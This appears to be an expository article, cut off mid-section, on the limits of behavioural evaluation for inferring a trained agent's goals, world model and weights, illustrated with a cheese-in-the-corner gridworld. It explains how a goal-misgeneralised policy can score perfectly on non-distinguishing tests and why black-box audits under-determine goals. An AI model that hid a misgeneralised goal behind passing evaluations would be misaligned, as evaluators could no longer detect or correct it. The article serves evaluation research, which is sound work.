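# What behavioural evaluation of trained agents can and cannot reveal about their learned internal structure

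## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In modern systems the program is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Nobody writes the agent's strategy by hand, and it is hard to read from the trained weights, so people usually judge an agent by running it on some tasks and measuring how well it does.

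A behavioural test shows whether the agent does the job in the situations tried. People often also want to know what the agent is aiming at, what it has learned about its surroundings, and whether it will keep doing the job elsewhere. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and they give two reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, whatever its goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

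### Policy, return and regret

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting situation until the task ends or time runs out. The return of an episode is the total reward collected, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, an agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner.

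Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best expected return achievable, R_max. If w is the full list of parameters, π_w is the policy they produce, and R(w) is that policy's expected return, then the regret is G(w) = R_max − R(w). Zero regret means that no other policy would do better on average. The average is over the training distribution, which is the mix of starting situations that training episodes come from, or over another mix that a tester chooses. A policy can have zero regret on one mix and high regret on another.

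The step from parameters to policy and the step from policy to regret can each lose information, because different parameters can produce the same policy and different policies can have the same regret. Behavioural evaluation, meaning any test that uses only what the agent does in response to its inputs, has to work backwards through these steps.

### The cheese-in-the-corner gridworld

One toy example is a maze from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) removes the inner walls, leaving an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with a wall around it. The mouse and the cheese occupy different cells, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states.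 At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the cheese on step T ends the episode with a return of γ^(T−1), and running out of time gives zero.

A single parameter, α, controls the training distribution. With probability α, the environment places the mouse and cheese uniformly at random in two different cells. Otherwise, it puts the cheese in the top-left corner and varies only the mouse's position.

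Networks trained at values in between tend to pass through three policies, which Elliott and colleagues number as phases of training:

- The coin-flip policy (phase 1) moves up half the time and left half the time, whatever the state.
- The corner policy (phase 2) takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and chooses one that passes through the cheese when such a path exists.
- The cheese policy (phase 3) takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever it is.

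Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts at the other end of the top row, ten cells away. The corner policy and the cheese policy both reach it in ten moves. At the discount factor of 0.98 used in many of the experiments, their return is 0.98^9, or 0.834. The coin-flip policy bumps into the top wall on half its moves, so it needs twenty moves on average, and its expected return is 0.684. An evaluator can easily distinguish the coin-flip policy from the other two by average score, but can't distinguish those two from each other, because with the cheese in the corner both take a shortest path from every starting cell and have exactly zero regret.

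When the cheese is placed uniformly at random, the corner policy reaches it only if the mouse starts no higher than the cheese and no further left, because the policy only moves up or left. Of the 121 possible pairs of rows, 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 meet the first condition, and 66 of the 121 pairs of columns meet the second. That makes 66 × 66 = 4,356 combinations, including 121 that put the mouse and cheese in the same cell. Excluding those, the corner policy succeeds from 4,235 of the 14,520 states, or 29.2%. From the rest, it runs to the corner and stays there until time is up. The cheese policy succeeds from all 14,520 states.

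### Five things inside an agent

"Internal structure" can mean at least five different things, and evidence about one of them may be worth little for another.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent might take. Attributing a goal to an agent means claiming that it acts as if to collect as much of that reward as it can. The same moves can fit more than one goal. Under the corner policy, the mouse could be described as heading for the corner and taking the cheese if it happens to be on the way, or as trying to reach the cheese but never having learned to go right or down. Arghal and colleagues warn about this confusion of goal with ability. The distinction matters because goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, is a different fault from incompetence and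 probably needs a different repair.

A world model is information inside the agent about how its environment changes in response to actions. In the gridworld, this would include the fact that moving left shifts the mouse one column unless a wall is there. The term is also used more broadly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how world model, goal and policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's own result recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Each inference requires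 two of the three, so a policy alone is not enough to infer the goal or the world model in these ways.

The algorithm is the steps by which the network turns an observation into an action. The cheese policy could come from comparing the two positions and moving to reduce the difference. It could also come from 14,520 memorised answers, or from one routine for cheese up and to the left and another for everything else. All of these can produce the same moves.

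A representation is the form in which the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an action, encode some quantity. They might encode the mouse's position and the cheese's position separately, or only the offset between them. Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity off the activations. Finding a representation does not establish which goal the agent has. The corner policy also has to register where the cheese is to route through it, so it would not be surprising if a probe recovered the cheese's position in either agent.

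The last thing to infer is the parameterisation, the particular setting of the weights. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) trains a network with 197,444 parameters on this gridworld. A policy for the gridworld has only 3 × 14,520 = 43,560 degrees of freedom, because the four action probabilities in each of the 14,520 states must sum to one, leaving three free. No continuous map from the larger space to the smaller can be one-to-one, so some policies must correspond to many different settings of the weights, and behaviour alone cannot reveal which of them training has found.

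### Five grades of behavioural evidence

Behavioural evidence also ranges from a single number to a record of everything the agent would do, or even more. The corner and cheese policies are a good test of each level of evidence.

The weakest evidence is an average score. Whether it separates the two policies depends on the mix of situations it averages over. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. A situation where the cheese is always in the corner is non-distinguishing, so a million such episodes separate the policies no better than one does. The table gives the corner policy's results for other mixes, calculated from the definitions above with γ = 0.98. The cheese policy would show 100% and zero regret in every row.

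| α | Corner policy reaches the cheese | Its regret | Chance that ten episodes include no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 92.9% | 0.062 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 57.5% | 0.373 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 0.622 | under 0.001% |

At α = 0.01, a tester would see the mouse succeed 99.3% of the time and would probably attribute the failures to noise. Even a poor score does not identify its cause. At α = 0.6, a mouse that went straight for the cheese in a random 57.5% of episodes and sat still in the others would have the same success rate as the corner policy, even though the two behave differently.

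Recording an agent's actions in a sample of situations can reveal tendencies that a success rate cannot show, such as a pull towards an irrelevant object. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate text versions of small grids. In one variant, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were steps towards the key.

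The sample still has to include states where the two policies behave differently, and one move may not be enough to distinguish them. In 4,235 states, the cheese is directly right, directly below, or below and to the right, so the corner policy and the cheese policy must make different first moves. In another 6,050, the corner policy fails in the end, but its first move may match the cheese policy's. For example, both may start by going up if the cheese is up and to the right. A tester who records only single decisions may therefore miss a difference that whole episodes would show.

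If evaluators know the agent's preferred action in every situation, their evidence no longer depends on which situations they happened to observe. The gridworld has only 14,520 states, so they can list the preferred action in each one. That list immediately distinguishes the two policies, even if the cheese was always in the corner during training. For larger systems, evidence this complete is an ideal. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs for a complete picture to be tractable, so evaluators use rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try.

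Exact action probabilities give more information than a list of preferred actions. In 12,100 of the 14,520 states, the mouse and cheese share neither a row nor a column, so two first moves are equally good. A zero-regret agent can divide its probability between those two moves in any proportion. "Straight to the cheese" therefore describes a family of policies that only the probabilities can distinguish. Elliott and colleagues use these exact probabilities, treating a policy as a point with four coordinates per state, 58,080 in all. They count a network as being in a given phase when its distance from that phase's policies is less than 15% of the largest possible distance.

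Watching an agent does not directly reveal the probability it assigns to each action. In the classification that Casper and colleagues use, black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, while seeing sampling probabilities requires grey-box access, a partial view of the system's workings. A tester can still estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly. Arghal and colleagues ran their agent ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each action. They needed these counts because the model assigned nearly all its probability to a single action once it had written out its reasoning, which made that probability a poor measure of how uncertain it had been.

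Two networks may give exactly the same probabilities and still respond differently to further training. Suppose, for example, that a network's output is the product of two weights, u × v. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both give an output of 1. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so for a small step the output moves in proportion to u² + v². That is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the second network's output changes about fifty times as fast. Training the networks to compare them is still a behavioural test, since the tester changes the weights without reading them, but Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as needing white-box access or an arrangement that lets an auditor fine-tune the model without being able to copy it.

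Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this kind of evidence to study a sequence predictor, which raises the same question even though it is not a reinforcement-learning agent. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for systems it had not seen were almost perfect (R², the share of variation explained, was above 0.9999). To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Across five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law or made physical sense. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

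The result is strong evidence that learning to predict well had not made the network ready to reason with Newton's law, but weaker evidence about what the network contains. Vafa and colleagues tested how a model learns rather than what its fixed activations encode, and a network might encode the masses and distances but still fail to use them when briefly trained on a new task.

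## Theory: why the same behaviour fits many goals and mechanisms

Vafa and colleagues tried to recover a law of physics from a network's outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses an older problem, which is recovering a goal from an agent's actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that there are usually many.

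### Rewards that predict the same actions

The simplest example is a constant reward. If an agent receives the same reward at every step of a task that never ends, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal. (In the cheese gridworld, the constant has to be zero. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so a positive reward at every step would make it better to avoid the cheese.) A perfect record of the mouse's moves therefore can't rule out that the mouse has no preferences. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb gives a usable answer, but nothing in the behaviour favours that reward over the others that fit it.

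*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the constant reward is a misleading example, because it explains the agent's behaviour only under some models of the agent. In maximum-entropy models, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions random. With a constant reward, such an agent would move at random, so a mouse that heads for the cheese every time must have some other reward. This rules out the constant reward, but less trivial alternatives still fit the behaviour.

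Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the best-known family of them. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and is zero once the episode is over. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in s′. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Summed over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. No policy gains on any other, and the optimal policies stay as they were.

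Suppose Φ is 1 when the mouse is in the top-left corner and the cheese is elsewhere, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.98, the mouse now gets 0.98 for entering the corner, nearly as much as the 1 it gets for the cheese. It loses 0.02 for each step it stays there and 1 for leaving. Put the mouse one cell to the right of the corner, with the cheese two cells further right:

| What the mouse does | Return, cheese reward only | Return with the corner terms added |
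|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Visits the corner, then takes the cheese | 0.98³ = 0.941 | 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.941 = 0.941 |
| Enters the corner and stays for ever | 0 | 0.98 − 0.02 × (0.98 + 0.98² + …) = 0 |

An agent that maximises the second reward function behaves exactly like one that only wants cheese, though someone who read that function would probably think the mouse wanted to be in the corner. Even watching the agent learn may not reveal which reward function it was trained on. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates of future return already include the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

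Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. In a single known environment, many other changes preserve it too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what about the reward remains undetermined when a tester has unlimited data of a given kind.

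| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact action probabilities of a "noisily rational" agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of the same action |
| Episodes sampled from that agent | The same, plus rewards in situations it can never reach |
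| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Noise-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible events, and at least the overall scale |

A noisily rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA). Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action, and A is the action's advantage, or how much return the agent expects to gain or lose by taking that action now instead of following its best policy. If the agent moves up nine times as often as left, the advantage of up exceeds that of left by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β. A list of preferred actions doesn't show the size of this difference. The action probabilities do, but only if the tester knows β. Similarly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noise-free ones because the rate of mistakes shows how close the two options were.

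Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action can leave behaviour unchanged in one environment but change it in another. If a step lands in either of two cells with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each cell is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. If an outcome never happens, its reward can be anything without affecting behaviour. For example, a cheese-seeking mouse could also have a reward of 100 for stepping right and sliding two cells. On a dry floor nothing ever slides, so it behaves like any other cheese-seeking mouse. On a slippery floor it might ignore the cheese. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any average value. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, not just on the action and the state it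 started from.

Skalse and colleagues point out that most of this ambiguity is harmless if you only want a good policy for the same environment. But people usually attribute a goal to an agent to predict what it will do in a different environment, and there the ambiguity matters.

### Narrowing the set

The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises when rewards express the same preferences in different numbers, for example because one is twice the other. No experiment can remove it, but it hardly matters. Experimental ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and a tester can eliminate it by choosing the right ones. In one of the settings the paper studies, a small number of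 environments is enough.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for agents that also get a bonus for randomness. For such an agent, the reward and the policy are related by

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where λ is the size of the bonus, v(s) is the return the agent expects from state s, bonus included, and E averages over the possible next states. The tester sees π but not v, and any choice of v gives a reward that fits, which is potential shaping again. Now suppose the tester also sees an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor, or in a different environment. That gives a second equation for the same R. Subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves linear equations for the two unknown functions v. With four actions there are four equations per state for two unknowns. If the two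 settings differ enough for the equations not to be redundant, they fix the reward up to a constant.

The corner example shows why a second discount factor helps tell the two mice apart, even without the randomness bonus. With the same rewards as before (0.98 for entering the corner, −0.02 for staying, −1 for leaving) but a discount factor of 0.8, going straight to the cheese is worth 0.8, and sitting in the corner is worth 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90. The mouse that only wants cheese still goes right, while the mouse with the corner rewards goes left and stays in the corner.

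However, the tester has to use the right discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if they are wrong, the set of rewards that fit may not include the true reward. But in its experiments, only a small range of discount factors fit the data when there were enough different agents, so the tester can infer the discount factors too.

A larger problem is that these results assume an agent that pursues its goal well in every environment, as if it planned afresh each time. A trained network with fixed weights may perform badly on a slippery floor, and its behaviour there could reflect what it never learned more than its goal. Retraining it in the new environment would restore its competence, but might also change its goal.

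### When rationality is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the tester knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, whether it does so perfectly or with a known amount of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They were writing about machines that infer human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe the agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner, the procedure that turns rewards into policies, including any biases. A pair fits if p(R) is the observed policy. Even if the tester knows the complete policy and everything about the environment, every reward fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy.

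It's tempting to reply that such a planner is a cheat and that simpler explanations should win. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the cheats *are* simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object, and consider three explanations:

- The agent wants nothing (its reward is zero everywhere), and its planner just outputs the policy.
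- The agent gets 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent has the negative of that reward, and greedily takes the worst action.

Each of these explanations consists of a description of the policy plus a few lines of code. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. For the same reason, simplicity can't even determine the sign of the reward. If a planner p and reward R are a sensible explanation, we can negate the reward and have the planner negate it back, which adds perhaps one more instruction. Describing an agent as competently pursuing a goal is therefore about as simple as describing it as pursuing the opposite goal with perfect incompetence.

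They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, and that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The part they do prove assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is a single character. Neither point shows that simplicity can identify the sensible explanation, because even if that explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it. They also consider adjusting the measure of simplicity, for example by counting running time or by requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The second adjustment excludes the three explanations above, but other explanations can split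 the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

A mouse that goes to the corner may want the corner, or it may want cheese but be unable to go right or down. It may also hate cheese and be bad at avoiding it, or have no goal and just follow a list of moves. That last explanation would be absurd for a person, but it could be close to the truth for a small network. Testing the mouse in more environments doesn't settle the matter by itself, because a tester can extend each planner to cover whatever the mouse does next.

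Choosing between these explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. For example, assuming that the agent is usually better than chance at getting what it wants rules out the perfectly incompetent agent that hates cheese. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions. It is much less clear whether the same assumptions suit a neural network. A developer knows the reward used in training, which makes some goals more plausible than others, but that guide fails in cases of goal misgeneralisation. A wrong assumption can also lead to a wrong inference about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate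 problem from ambiguity, because any method for inferring a reward needs a model of how behaviour depends on it, and for humans the true relationship is very complex.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help distinguish between possible goals. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he'll probably win. If we could read her algorithm, and it computed the odds from the cards and called when they were above one half, we could conclude that she wanted money. They add that this works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest.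 They concede that in practice we'd watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she already knew Bob's hand, but we'd be relying on normative assumptions about people to interpret what we saw.

### Lookup tables

Alice's two algorithms agree on one hand of poker. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block had already described a machine that would reply as sensibly as an intelligent speaker throughout any hour-long typed conversation. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block imagines every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team picks out the ones in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins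 with it and types the next line. After each further remark in the hour, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and again types the next line.

The machine has every conversational capacity the definition requires, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He doesn't require that processing to resemble ours, and allows that Martians with quite different psychology could be intelligent, as long as they weren't doing something like looking up the answers.

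Critics have mostly attacked the machine's size. Block's own rough estimate is 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If a critic amends the definition to require sensible answers without an exponentially growing search, Block says the critic has conceded the point, because the new condition is about internal processing.

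Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logic but thinks it weakens the behavioural test very little. Given weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing a long enough conversation is overwhelming evidence that the machine isn't reciting from memory. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long the conversation must be. He allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a tiny unit of volume derived from fundamental physical constants, and assumes that conversation carries about 17 bits per second. A memory the size of the universe could then hold enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Signals also have to cross the memory in time, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic storage density, a machine a mile in radius would manage less than six seconds.

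In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) questions whether a lookup table must be as mindless as a toaster. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind, and a compiler then turns it into a giant table to make it faster. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them too.

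The premise of Block's argument that matters here is that two systems can give the same response to every input and get there by different steps. This premise doesn't depend on what intelligence is, and McDermott's compiled table is itself an example of it. Shieber's reply is stronger because it shows that behaviour plus a limit on size can rule out a mechanism. How much it rules out depends on the environment. In the cheese gridworld, a complete table of moves takes two bits for each of the 14,520 states, or under four kilobytes, and a network with 197,444 parameters may well have room for that. In a rich environment, no network could store every answer, but a network could still store some answers and compute the others, like the hybrid Block describes, which has a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for the rest. Researchers have since trained real networks that behave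 alike and compute differently.

### Many weights for one function

Networks that run the same algorithm can still have different weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes to the weights that never affect what a ReLU network computes. The neurons in such a network pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The first change is to swap neurons within a hidden layer, moving their connections with them. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10^89 ways. The second is to divide all the weights coming into a neuron by a positive number and multiply all the weights going out by the same number. For example, doubling a neuron's input and tripling its output has the same effect as leaving the input alone and multiplying the output by six.

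These symmetries relabel the network's computation without changing it, but they do affect training. The two settings of u and v in the previous section differ by this kind of rescaling, and they learned at very different speeds.

In many networks, the weights can also change in other ways without affecting behaviour. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) counts the independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, and finds that the count varies across parameter space. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in how much their behaviour reveals about their weights.

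For some networks, behaviour reveals nearly everything. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) showed that one can often recover a network's weights from its outputs alone. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. With a single input x, a crease at x = 2 where the slope rises by 6 indicates a neuron contributing something like 6 × max(0, x − 2). The contribution could equally be written as 3 × max(0, 2x − 4), which is the same function with the weights rescaled. In deeper networks, the creases bend where they meet those of earlier layers, which helps to show how the neurons are arranged. Phuong and Lampert proved that architectures whose layers never get wider include networks whose function completely determines their weights, apart from swapping neurons and rescaling.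 More general work has followed, including *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). However, an architecture can have identifiable parameter settings without training ever finding one.

Behaviour can therefore sometimes determine what is inside a network, but the tester in these results has the exact output for every input on a continuous range, and usually knows the architecture. Someone testing an agent has much less information. The cheese gridworld has only 14,520 separate inputs, so the tester cannot vary the input continuously to find a crease. Even the exact probabilities in every state would provide only 43,560 numbers, which leaves at least 153,884 independent directions in which a slight change to the 197,444 weights has no first-order effect on the policy. The tester also has to estimate those probabilities from the agent's actions. A hundred runs from one state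 estimate a probability of one half to within about 0.05, and making that ten times more precise takes ten thousand runs. Finding a crease requires far better precision than that, because the tester has to detect a change in slope.

Even if a tester overcame all this and recovered every weight, they would still have to work out what the weights do. The agent's developer has the same problem despite having the weights from the start.

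## Theory: when competent behaviour reveals a world model

Behaviour can reveal a lot about what an agent has learned of its environment, even if it leaves most of the agent's weights undetermined. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, a tester can work out how the environment responds to actions just by asking what the agent would do first under different goals. The ambiguity of rewards is not a problem here because the tester sets the goals.

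### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. An agent that takes action a in state s moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and from any state it can eventually reach any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. The tester knows the list of states and actions, because the goals refer to them. A world model here means a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities, each within some error bound of the true value.

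The agent receives a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. The same inputs always produce the same action. A simple goal specifies states the agent must reach or actions it must take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The tester can chain simple goals in order and join chains with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain, so "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth three.

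The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 48% of the time.

The theorem states that for n above 1, the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

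|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates get better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. The theorem does not depend on the agent's architecture or how it learned.

### Finding the switch

Take the cheese gridworld, remove the cheese so that nothing ends the episode, and make one cell slippery. When the mouse steps right from this cell, it slides two cells with probability 0.35. The tester, who doesn't know this number, gives the mouse a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

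- Move up now. Then step right from the slippery cell 20 times in all, sliding at most k times.
- Move down now. Then step right from the slippery cell 20 times in all, sliding more than k times.

The mouse's first move commits it to one of two outcomes, sliding at most k times in 20 attempts or sliding more than k times. After that, it only has to keep returning to the cell, and the number of slides is a matter of chance. Each attempt has a 35% chance of a slide, so the mouse's best chance of success is the probability of the outcome it chose.

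| k | Chance of at most k slides | Chance of more than k slides | Perfect agent's opening move | Moves open to an agent with δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.8% | 88.2% | Down | Down |
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | Down | Down |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | Down | Either |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | Up | Either |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | Up | Up |

The tester raises k until the mouse switches from down to up. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35. This estimate is exact only because 0.35 × 20 is a whole number, but a perfect agent always switches at a k within 1 of 20P, so the error is at most 1/20.

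A less reliable agent can choose the worse bet when the two bets have similar chances of success. With δ = 0.4, it can do so whenever the worse bet's chance is at least 60% of the better one's, which is true at k = 6 and k = 7. It may therefore switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.30 and 0.40. Each attempt adds two simple goals to the chain and the opening move adds one, so the whole chain has depth 41. For that depth, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.14. This bound is looser than the true range because the proof uses an inequality that covers every case.

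The tester only has to watch the opening move, not the 20 attempts. They can find the switch in about five questions by halving the range of k each time. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. For a mouse in 121 cells, that model contains 121 × 4 × 121 = 58,564 probabilities.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The method depends on goals that involve repeated attempts. Suppose an agent only pursues goals that its next move will achieve or fail, and is perfect at those. If the goal is to land two cells to the right, the mouse should step right whether this works 35% of the time or 1% of the time. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A second theorem in the same paper shows that such an agent's policy places no bound on any single transition probability. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the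 same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so any record of choices is consistent with any probabilities.

Competent agents can also be ignorant of rare events. If the mouse slid only 1% of the time, it would have an 82% chance of never sliding in 20 attempts, so it would bet on never sliding, and the tester would estimate the probability of a slide as zero. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about such slides. In a real environment, the rare transitions may include the accidents a tester most wants to know about.

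In principle, deeper goals would solve this, since the error bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it means that a tester can't make the estimates as precise as they like by setting ever deeper goals.

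Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent could then be certified on the parts of the environment it handles well, regardless of what it does elsewhere. However, their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent's choices against a known probability but not to find an unknown one. The original theorem has a similar problem, because checking that an agent's failure rate is below δ requires knowing the best achievable chance of success, which depends on the probabilities the tester is trying to find. Someone studying an unfamiliar environment would have to take the agent's competence partly on trust.

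An experiment in *General agents contain world models* tested what happens when the agent isn't competent at everything. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities. The agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and every one of them failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee empty. A simplified version of the method still worked fairly well on average:

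| Maximum goal depth | Mean error after 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 hardly reduced the error, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. These agents built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

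*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why average performance can be enough to recover a world model. If an agent's regret is low on average across the paired goals, the average error of the recovered model is low too. But part of the error bound is proportional to the average regret, and deeper goals do not reduce that part. The result also covers only what the goals test, because an agent need not distinguish situations that make no difference to any goal it faces.

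### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof requires an agent that never randomises and always knows where it is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

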